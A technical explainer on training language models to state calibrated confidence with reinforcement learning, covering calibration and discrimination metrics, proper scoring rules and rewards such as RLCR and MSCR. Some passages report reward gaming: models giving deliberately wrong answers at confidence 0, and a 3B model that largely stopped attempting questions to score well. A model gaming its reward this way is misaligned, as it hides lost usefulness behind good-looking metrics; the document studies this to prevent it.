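# Ranking and discrimination terms in rewards for language-model confidence

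## How confidence can be calibrated and still say nothing

A language model can write, next to its answer, a probability that the answer is correct, which researchers call verbalized confidence. If this number is reliable, a user can act on an answer marked 0.95 and pass one marked 0.2 to a person or a stronger model. Models not trained to do this do it poorly, so several groups now train them with reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and a confidence, a checker marks the answer right or wrong, and a formula uses the confidence and the mark to compute a reward that training increases. Some of these formulas give a full or nearly full reward to a model that writes the same number every time. Ranking terms are added to the reward to try to prevent this. They make the reward for one answer's confidence depend on how it compares with the confidence of other answers.

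### Where the number comes from

An older alternative to verbalized confidence is the probability a language model assigns to its own answer. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so this measure requires no extra computation. It works well when the whole answer is one token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of A, B, C and D amount to a prediction, and in base models, which have only learned to predict text, that prediction is often calibrated, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Free text is harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer with different token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled many answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. By this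 measure, base models were well calibrated on question answering, but instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering.

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) describe why likelihood is hard to use as a measure of a reasoning model's confidence. The likelihood of the full reasoning trace includes many tokens unrelated to the final answer. The likelihood of the last few tokens depends heavily on the reasoning before them, so it reflects whether the answer follows from that reasoning, and an answer can follow from reasoning that is wrong.

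Verbalized confidence is attractive mainly because a reward can be applied to it directly. It also refers to the answer as a whole, and anyone who can read the response can read it. Before training, however, it is not necessarily a better signal than token probabilities. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, token probabilities distinguished right from wrong decisions better than verbalized confidence for all six models. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, found verbalized confidence close to uninformative on the first turn. It scored 0.564 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while token likelihood scored about 0.85. After a user tried to persuade the model to change its answer, verbalized confidence scored higher, at 0.729 against 0.630.

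### Measuring calibration

Let $c_i$ be the confidence the model states for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Confidence is calibrated when, among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

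$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 0.9 chance of getting each of the 50 easy ones right and a 0.3 chance for each of the 50 hard ones. If the results match these odds exactly, it gets 45 easy questions and 15 hard ones right, 60 in all. The share of correct answers, called the base rate π, is therefore 0.6.

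If the model writes 0.6 beside every answer, all 100 answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.6, so ECE is zero. If it instead writes 0.9 beside the easy answers and 0.3 beside the hard ones, the answers fall in two bins, with 45 of 50 correct in the first and 15 of 50 in the second. Accuracy equals mean confidence in each bin, so ECE is also zero, although a user would find the second model far more useful.

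The Brier score can. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, with lower values better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

If the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, each of the 60 correct answers adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the total squared error and each of the 40 wrong ones adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 9.6 + 14.4 = 24, so the Brier score over the 100 answers is 0.24. If the model instead gives 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.3 on the hard ones, the easy questions add 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5 and the hard ones add 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 10.5. The total is then 15 and the score is 0.15. The Brier score combines calibration and how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones in a single number.

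### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination is the separation taken alone, and its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. A tie counts as half a win. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect answers,

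$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

The example has 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, which make 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If every answer gets a confidence of 0.6, every pair ties and AUROC is 0.5, the same as random ranking. If easy answers get 0.9 and hard ones get 0.3, the 45 correct easy answers rank above the 35 wrong hard ones, giving 1,575 correctly ordered pairs. Pairs within the easy group (45 × 5 = 225) and within the hard group (15 × 35 = 525) tie, and each of these 750 ties counts as half, adding 375. In the remaining 75 pairs, a wrong easy answer ranks above a correct hard one, which adds nothing. AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.8125.

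Many users care less about random pairs than about which answers to keep. Selective prediction is the practice of accepting the most confident answers and setting the rest aside. Its vocabulary is small: coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages that error rate over every possible coverage. Sort the answers from most to least confident, write $y_{(j)}$ for the correctness of the $j$-th, and

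$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(1-y_{(j)}\bigr)$$

A lower AURC is better. If ties are ordered randomly, the model that always reports 0.6 has an expected AURC of 0.40, since any slice of a shuffled list contains 40% errors on average. The 0.9/0.3 model gets about 0.19, because its first fifty answers contain 10% errors. With 60 correct answers out of 100, the lowest possible value is about 0.10, which requires ranking all 60 first.

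Coverage at risk (C@r) fixes the error rate the user will put up with and asks how much the model can then answer. In the definition of Rodriguez and Rohrbach, a threshold τ accepts every answer with confidence of at least τ. Write $C(\tau)$ for the resulting coverage and $R(\tau)$ for the error rate among the accepted answers. Then

$$C@r=\max_{\tau:\;R(\tau)\le r}C(\tau)$$

With *r* written as a percentage, the 0.9/0.3 model has a C@10 of 50%, because a threshold of 0.9 accepts the easy half, and 10% of those answers are wrong. The model that always reports 0.6 has a C@10 of zero, because any threshold accepts either every answer, at 40% error, or none. C@5 is zero for both. The easy answers all have the same confidence, so no threshold can accept only some of them, and two calibrated values are too coarse for a user who tolerates only 5% error. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and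 colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea under the name non-rejection rate, at tolerances of 5, 10 and 20%.

### Three forms of collapse

A model whose confidence has collapsed states nearly the same number for every answer. If that number is $c$, AUROC is 0.5 whatever $c$ is, and the other two scores depend only on how far $c$ lies from the base rate:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=|c-\pi|,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\pi(1-\pi)+(c-\pi)^2$$

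A model that gives every answer the same confidence can settle in one of three places. The base rate, 0.6 here, gives an ECE of zero and the lowest Brier score any constant can reach. A hedge of 0.5 gives an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score that is 0.25 however good or bad the answers are. A high default, such as 0.9, gives an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. Untrained models come closest to this third case. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three of them and found that fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 0.5.

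A model that always states 0.9 confidence is easy to catch when its accuracy is 60%, but not on an easier test where its accuracy is 90%. Its confidence then equals the base rate, so its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.09, lower than the 0.15 of the model that can tell easy questions from hard ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this case for ECE. For the Brier score, Pacchiardi and colleagues include Robert Winkler's rescaled version, which gives a perfect predictor 1 and a predictor that always states the average 0.

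Suppose a model were rewarded only for low ECE. The constant 0.6 would get the maximum reward because its ECE is already zero. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) shows that a constant confidence equal to the accuracy has zero ECE for any number of bins, so changing the number of bins would not help. The 0.9/0.3 model would get the same reward, so training on this reward would not favor it over the constant. The constant is presumably also easier to learn, since it is a single number.

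ECE can also hide differences between measured confidence signals, though to a lesser extent. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of confidence and found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically. Yet agreement among repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of verbal confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects how much accuracy varies across the stated confidence values. The pooled ECEs came from different sets of questions for each signal, which weakens the comparison somewhat. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a method that learned confidence from correctness labels alone mostly matched a rival on ECE but had a worse AUROC when labels were few. The paper interprets this as a sign that the method had learned global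 trends, such as the average accuracy, but not finer distinctions.

### How a reward reaches the model

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the model samples several responses, called rollouts, and the reward formula scores each one. GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight rollouts are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25, the two correct rollouts have an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and that question contributes no learning signal. Some papers, including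 *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), omit the division. The subtraction matters for any reward based on ranking because it compares a rollout only with others for the same question, while AUROC, AURC and C@r also compare answers to different questions. If every rollout received the same batch-wide AUROC as its reward, the subtraction would cancel it, so each rollout needs its own share.

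### Ranking without calibration

A model can also rank its answers perfectly while being poorly calibrated. Suppose the model in the example writes 0.52 beside every correct answer and 0.51 beside every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.52 accepts all 60 correct answers and no errors. But the probabilities are far off, because answers at 0.52 are always right and answers at 0.51 are always wrong. With a separate bin for each value, ECE is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.492. With ten equal-width bins, both values fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and ECE drops to 0.084, which makes the miscalibration look minor. The Brier score is 0.242, slightly worse than the 0.240 for a model that writes 0.6 every time.

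| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AURC | C@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 always | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.5 always | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.9 always | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.9 if easy, 0.3 if hard | 0 | 0.150 | 0.8125 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 0.52 if correct, 0.51 if wrong | 0.492 | 0.242 | 1 | 0.10 | 60% |

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude from this kind of mismatch in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, and that anyone who wants good selection should train for it directly. Calibration is often easy to fix after training, which strengthens their case.

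The usual fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling. For a single probability, it divides the log-odds by a constant *T*, chosen on held-out data; a *T* above 1 pulls overconfident values towards the middle. This preserves the order of the values, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change. *Safety-Flag* needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0 to calibrate its general-purpose models, and the ordering of their decisions did not change. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* fitted temperatures mostly between 5 and 10 and got competitive ECE but unsatisfactory AUROC. It explains that such temperatures lower confidence across all questions until the overall level is near the accuracy, which is a step towards the base-rate constant.

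As a small exception, temperature scaling can reorder some examples when a classifier chooses among more than two classes and its confidence is the probability of the top class. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested temperature scaling on image classifiers and found that it consistently improved ECE but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders predictions, improved selective performance the most.

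The two faults differ in how easily they can be fixed. The model that writes 0.52 and 0.51 can be corrected by a rule that maps 0.52 to 1 and 0.51 to 0. The rule needs a shift as well as temperature scaling, because both numbers are above 0.5 and scaling alone would move them in the same direction. For the model that always writes 0.6, any rule applied to the number returns the same result for every question, so separating easy questions from hard ones requires information other than that number.

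## Rewards that add a scoring rule to correctness

Training can bring that information into the number only if the reward checks each confidence against the outcome of its own answer. A scoring rule does this. It takes a stated probability and what actually happened, and returns a score. The rule is proper if the expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one. The squared error $(c-y)^2$, which the Brier score averages, is proper. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected squared error of stating $c$ is

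$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

and this is smallest at $c=p$.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this error from the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

At confidence 0, correct and wrong answers both earn 0. At confidence 1, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At confidence 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36. At any stated confidence $c$, a correct answer earns $2c$ more than a wrong one.

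### Why a deliberate error does not pay

Because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, it can avoid calibration error by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward does not favor this strategy. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is correct. When confidence is set this way, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

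The claim about honesty holds because the scoring rule is proper and the correctness term does not depend on $c$. The claim about answers holds because the expected reward at $c=p$ is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which rises with $p$. An honest attempt with a 0.3 chance of success earns 0.09 on average, more than the 0 earned by the deliberate error.

Not every proper rule passes this test. Take a reward $\lambda y-S(c,y)$, where $S$ is a proper rule with lower scores better and $\lambda$ is the value of a correct answer. As $p$ rises, the expected reward of an honest report changes at the rate $\lambda-S(p,1)+S(p,0)$, so it never falls if $S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda$ for every $p$. For the squared error this difference is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so $\lambda=1$ is enough. The log score is $-\ln c$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its difference, $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, grows without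 limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite $\lambda$ is large enough. With $\lambda=1$, an honest attempt with a 0.3 chance of being correct earns −0.31 on average, while the deliberate error earns 0. The deliberate error remains the better choice up to a chance of about 0.65.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a small guessing game. The model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then can either predict the next draw or write an invalid option with confidence 0. Under the log score, the model learned to write the invalid option nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. Under RLCR, it reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, however, their log-score version did not collapse in this way and lost less than three points of accuracy.

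Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find the problem on real questions, using a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. They tested it on a version of HotpotQA with some passages missing, where questions require combining facts from several passages. Adding the log score to correctness cut accuracy from 0.63 to 0.20 on easy questions and from 0.21 to 0.02 on hard ones. Doubling the squared error in RLCR's reward also violates the condition, since the expected honest reward becomes $2p^2-p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half. This reward cut accuracy on the hard questions to 0.10. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to about zero. With RLCR's own weighting, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of correctness-only training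 on the HotpotQA version and within about two points on DeepMath.

*Rewarding Doubt*, by Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), uses a clipped log score as the whole reward, with no added term for correctness. A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, before clipping. This is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1, so an answer that is certain to be wrong earns as much as one that is certain to be right. When Tan and colleagues trained answers and confidence together on the log score alone, or on the Brier score alone, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset. Damani and colleagues also saw accuracy collapse with a Brier-only reward. The collapse disappeared when they followed a suggestion from *Rewarding Doubt* and applied the reward only to the text in which the model analyzes and states its confidence, not to the answer.

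### What discrimination earns

RLCR's formula never compares one answer with another, yet it does reward discrimination. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where this comes from. Group the $N$ answers by stated confidence, so that $n_k$ answers have confidence $c_k$ and a share $a_k$ of them is correct. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

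Reliability measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated model. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Resolution is zero when every answer has the same confidence, and grows as the stated confidences separate the answers into groups with different accuracies.

RLCR's average reward is π minus the Brier score. A model that always states the base rate has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its average reward is $\pi-\pi(1-\pi)=\pi^2$. Now let $p$ be the chance of success that the model can work out for each answer, and suppose it states that chance. Each answer earns $p^2$ in expectation, and the average over answers is

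$$\mathbb E[p^2]=\pi^2+\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

In the running example, a model that always states 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.36. The model that states 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones gets $(0.81+0.09)/2=0.45$. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two chances of being correct.

Constant confidence is therefore optimal under RLCR only if the model cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be correct. The same is true of other strictly proper rules. As Tan and colleagues show for the rewards they study, the expected reward of an honest report is a strictly convex function of $p$, so its average over varying values of $p$ is higher than its value at the average $p$. If the reward depends on correctness alone, the expected reward is linear in $p$, and discrimination does not increase it.

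But the gain in reward can be very small. Suppose the two groups of questions had success chances of 0.65 and 0.55. The base rate is still 0.6, and stating the right chance for each group raises the average reward from 0.36 to 0.3625 and AUROC from 0.5 to 0.552. The gap between the groups and the gain in AUROC are each one sixth of their original size, but the gain in reward is only one thirty-sixth. An answer given at confidence 0.6 gets 1.2 more reward if it is right than if it is wrong. In GRPO, the advantage includes this random variation along with the small gain from more accurate confidence.

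### RLCR in practice

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the passages needed for each answer to vary how answerable the questions were. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty in writing and then stated a confidence. The table gives results on HotpotQA. The row for answer-token probability uses the correctness-only model but takes its confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are right.

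| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Brier reward on the confidence text only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| RLCR with the log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
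| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error, lowered accuracy by about one point, and raised AUROC from chance to 0.69. The token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.72, but were badly calibrated. Across six datasets outside the training data, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.50 and 0.46 for correctness-only training. With training on mathematics, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 and the separate classifier had 0.78. Adding a short round of supervised training on written uncertainty analyses before the reinforcement learning raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 as well.

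A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, the baseline from Murphy's decomposition, is harder to beat than correctness-only training. At 62.1% accuracy, a model that always wrote 0.621 would have a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's 0.21 is only about 0.025 better. The model trained with the Brier reward on its confidence text scored 0.24, about the same as a constant at its own base rate, and its AUROC was barely above chance. This is close to confidence collapse, even though the reward is strictly proper. Damani and colleagues suggest that this run did poorly because it started from the model already trained on correctness, whose outputs may have lost variety.

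Their results with other models are also weaker on this test. OLMo-2-7B trained with RLCR had an AUROC of 0.58 on HotpotQA and a Brier score of 0.24, the same to two decimals as using a constant confidence. Qwen3-8B also had an AUROC of 0.58, and its Brier score of 0.28 was worse than the 0.24 from a constant confidence. Both models separated right answers from wrong ones better on the other datasets, with average AUROCs of 0.65 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.71 for Qwen3-8B.

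The main RLCR model's confidences on HotpotQA covered the full range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, but other groups have since measured only a narrow gap between the confidence RLCR gives to right and to wrong answers. The correctness-only model gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1. This made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy spurious.

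### One reward, many abstention thresholds

The squared error has a practical interpretation. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least $t$, and otherwise treats it as an abstention. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the payoff as $1-t$ for accepting a correct answer, $-t$ for accepting a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Accepting an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct yields $p-t$ on average, so it is worthwhile exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$.

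Now add up this payoff over users with every threshold from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence $c$ is acceptable only to users whose threshold is at most $c$, so the total is

$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt=cy-\tfrac12c^2$$

Twice this is $2cy-c^2$. Since $y$ is 0 or 1, this equals $y-(c-y)^2$, which is RLCR's reward.

The integral also shows which users gain from discrimination. In the running example, users with thresholds below 0.3 accept every answer from either model and users with thresholds above 0.9 accept none, so neither group gains. A user with a threshold of 0.6 gains most. For this user, accepting every answer from the constant model has an expected payoff of 0, while accepting only the easy half from the informed model yields $0.5\times(0.9-0.6)=0.15$ per question. The gain falls linearly to zero at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, so its graph is a triangle with area 0.045. Doubling that area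 gives 0.09, the variance found above.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a random threshold in each prompt and rewarded the model for answering or abstaining accordingly. The model behaved much the same whatever the threshold, so they turned to the integral. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is partly responsible for the failure, according to He and colleagues. If a group of rollouts contains only two distinct rewards, the division removes the size of the gap between them, which reflects how heavily an error is penalized at that threshold. Without the division, and with smaller penalties at high thresholds, their model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Tan and colleagues also train without the division, as do Damani and colleagues, who suggest that dropping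 it might help the model learn from examples where its confidence is extremely miscalibrated.

Integrating over thresholds avoids having to teach the model each one separately. It also allows some thresholds to count more than others. Wu and colleagues show that the result is a strictly proper rule as long as every threshold has some weight. Equal weights give RLCR's reward. Their alternative uses a truncated Beta(0,0) distribution, with weight proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$ between a small cutoff ε and $1-ε$, so that the most lenient and most cautious users count most. They call the resulting model Confidence-CE, and the reward appears to be the one that later comparisons label BC-Beta. With $c$ clipped to the same range and $L=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, it is

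$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac1L\,\ln\dfrac{c}{\varepsilon} & \text{if the answer is correct}\\[2ex]\dfrac1L\,\ln\dfrac{1-c}{1-\varepsilon} & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

This reward uses a log score and takes the values 1, 0, 0 and −1 at the two ends of the clipped range, as RLCR does, so a deliberate error has no advantage. Tan and colleagues tested the same reward, up to an added constant, with ε = 1/203, and accuracy stayed level with correctness-only training.

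Moving weight to the extremes leaves less in the middle, where the informed model gains its advantage in the running example. With ε at 0.01, its advantage over the constant 0.6 is about 0.045, half of what it is under RLCR. Wu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. Equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.955 and 75.5% accuracy, against 0.894 and 70.1% for the Beta weights. AUROC was also lower under the Beta weights on the 2025 AIME and on a harder set of competition problems. The Beta weights did better on a measure of how much the ratio of correct to wrong accepted answers improves as thresholds rise. These differences may not come from the weights alone, because the Beta run used GRPO and the equal-weights run used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network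 to predict rewards. PPO with a plain correctness reward already reached an AUROC of 0.877.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

RLCR gives a reward of 0 to any answer at confidence 0, whether correct or wrong, so the reward ranges for correct and wrong answers meet at that point. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that this makes training sensitive to how hard the questions are. The expected reward $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of success, is consistent with their concern because it gives little incentive to improve answers to hard questions. Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under a plain correctness reward.

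Their remedy is the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR), part of a framework called Calibration Agentic RL (CAR):

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\beta_2c^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Every correct answer earns at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, whatever the confidence. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ need care, however. The confidence that maximizes the expected reward is

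$$c=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)}$$

which equals $p$ only if the constants are equal. If $\beta_1$ is larger, the reward favors overconfidence. If both equal β, the whole formula reduces to $(1+\beta)y-\beta(c-y)^2$. Apart from overall scale, this is RLCR with a weight of $\beta/(1+\beta)$ on the squared error. The margin therefore comes from counting calibration less relative to correctness, and discrimination also counts for less relative to correctness.

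Xuan and colleagues trained models that search Wikipedia before answering. They compared MSCR with RLCR and with a version of RLCR that gives the squared error one third of its usual weight. The results below are for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Reward | 3B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | 7B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
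|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 61.1% | 0.363 | 0.563 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 65.2% | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| RLCR, one-third weight | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 67.7% | 0.281 | 0.629 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 69.3% | 0.238 | 0.637 |

The 3B model trained with RLCR scored very well on calibration and discrimination but lost half its accuracy, which Xuan and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. Its Brier score, 0.091, equals its ECE, and the two also match on the other two test sets, as happens when a model writes only 0 and 1 as its confidence. The model probably stopped attempting many questions and marked those answers 0, which makes them very easy to rank below the rest. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of useful confidence unless accuracy has held up.

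MSCR kept accuracy at or above the correctness-only level here and still improved AUROC. Its lead over one-third-weight RLCR is small, as expected, since the two formulas are so similar when their constants are equal. Its Brier score on the 3B model, 0.303, equals its ECE, so its confidences may also be mostly extreme values.

RLCR does not lower accuracy in every experiment. Damani and colleagues measured a drop of about one point on HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues saw little change with a model of the same size and family as the 3B model here, and the 7B model in the table gained four points over correctness-only training. However, that 7B model's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions outside its training data. The theorem describes the best policy, but training can settle on a worse one.

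Tan and colleagues prove that a reward at least weakly encourages both honest confidence and best effort if and only if it is a threshold-weighted reward plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, with the amount for right answers at least as large as the amount for wrong ones. This form covers both variants, since Wu and colleagues change the weights and Xuan and colleagues add a fixed gap between the two amounts.

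### Which scoring rule to use

Since only users with thresholds between the true chance and the stated one make a different decision because of a misstatement, the weights determine what each kind of error costs. Stating $c$ when the chance is $p$ loses an expected reward of

$$\left|\int_p^c (t-p)\,m(t)\,dt\right|$$

where $m(t)$ is the weight on threshold $t$ under the payoff above. RLCR has $m=2$ everywhere, and the loss is $(c-p)^2$. If the weight falls as $t$ rises, overstating confidence costs less than understating it by the same amount, and training should lean towards overconfidence.

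Tan and colleagues built a family of rewards on this principle, ranging from those that favor overconfidence to those that favor underconfidence, and trained three small models with them. Average confidence relative to accuracy mostly moved in the predicted direction, except for a Qwen3 model on DeepMath that often failed to produce a valid format. Passing their theoretical safety tests did not guarantee good accuracy. One reward at the underconfident end, which weights high thresholds very heavily, passes them all, but the 3B model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.33 on easy DeepMath questions, compared with 0.53 for correctness-only training.

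Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper scoring rules in forecasting, where the model gives the probability of a future event. The reward needs no correctness term there, even with the plain log score, because the model cannot raise its score by answering badly to make the event fail. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions built from news events and tested it on 965 others. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{c^2+(1-c)^2}$, and two rules that weight thresholds by a Beta distribution. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) to those near 0.5.

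| Training reward | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

Events occurred in 28.5% of the test questions, so a constant forecast at that rate would have a Brier score of 0.204. All the models, including the untrained one, beat that score. Beta(8,8) was clearly the weakest reward. Its weight at a threshold of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5, so it gives almost no reward for distinguishing a 5% event from a 15% event, and many of the events in the test were unlikely.

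The differences among the other four rules are harder to interpret because the main comparison has only one training run per rule. The model trained with the Brier score also wrote more than twice as many tokens as the one trained with the log score, so it used more computation. The change from the untrained model is clearer. Each of the four rules cut ECE by about half or more, while the largest gain in AUROC was 0.026.

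## Why trained confidence bunches on a few values, and fixes that leave the reward alone

A proper scoring rule gives informative confidence a higher average reward than constant confidence, but it can score only the numbers a model writes during training. GRPO trains the model on its own current responses. If the model almost never writes 0.2, it has few chances to learn that 0.2 gets a higher reward than 0.9 when the answer is doubtful.

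### Starting from high numbers

Wang and colleagues call a model's distribution of confidence before reinforcement learning its confidence prior. The three models they sampled, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, mostly gave one of a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a calibration reward on about 37,000 mathematics questions to see whether the values would spread out.

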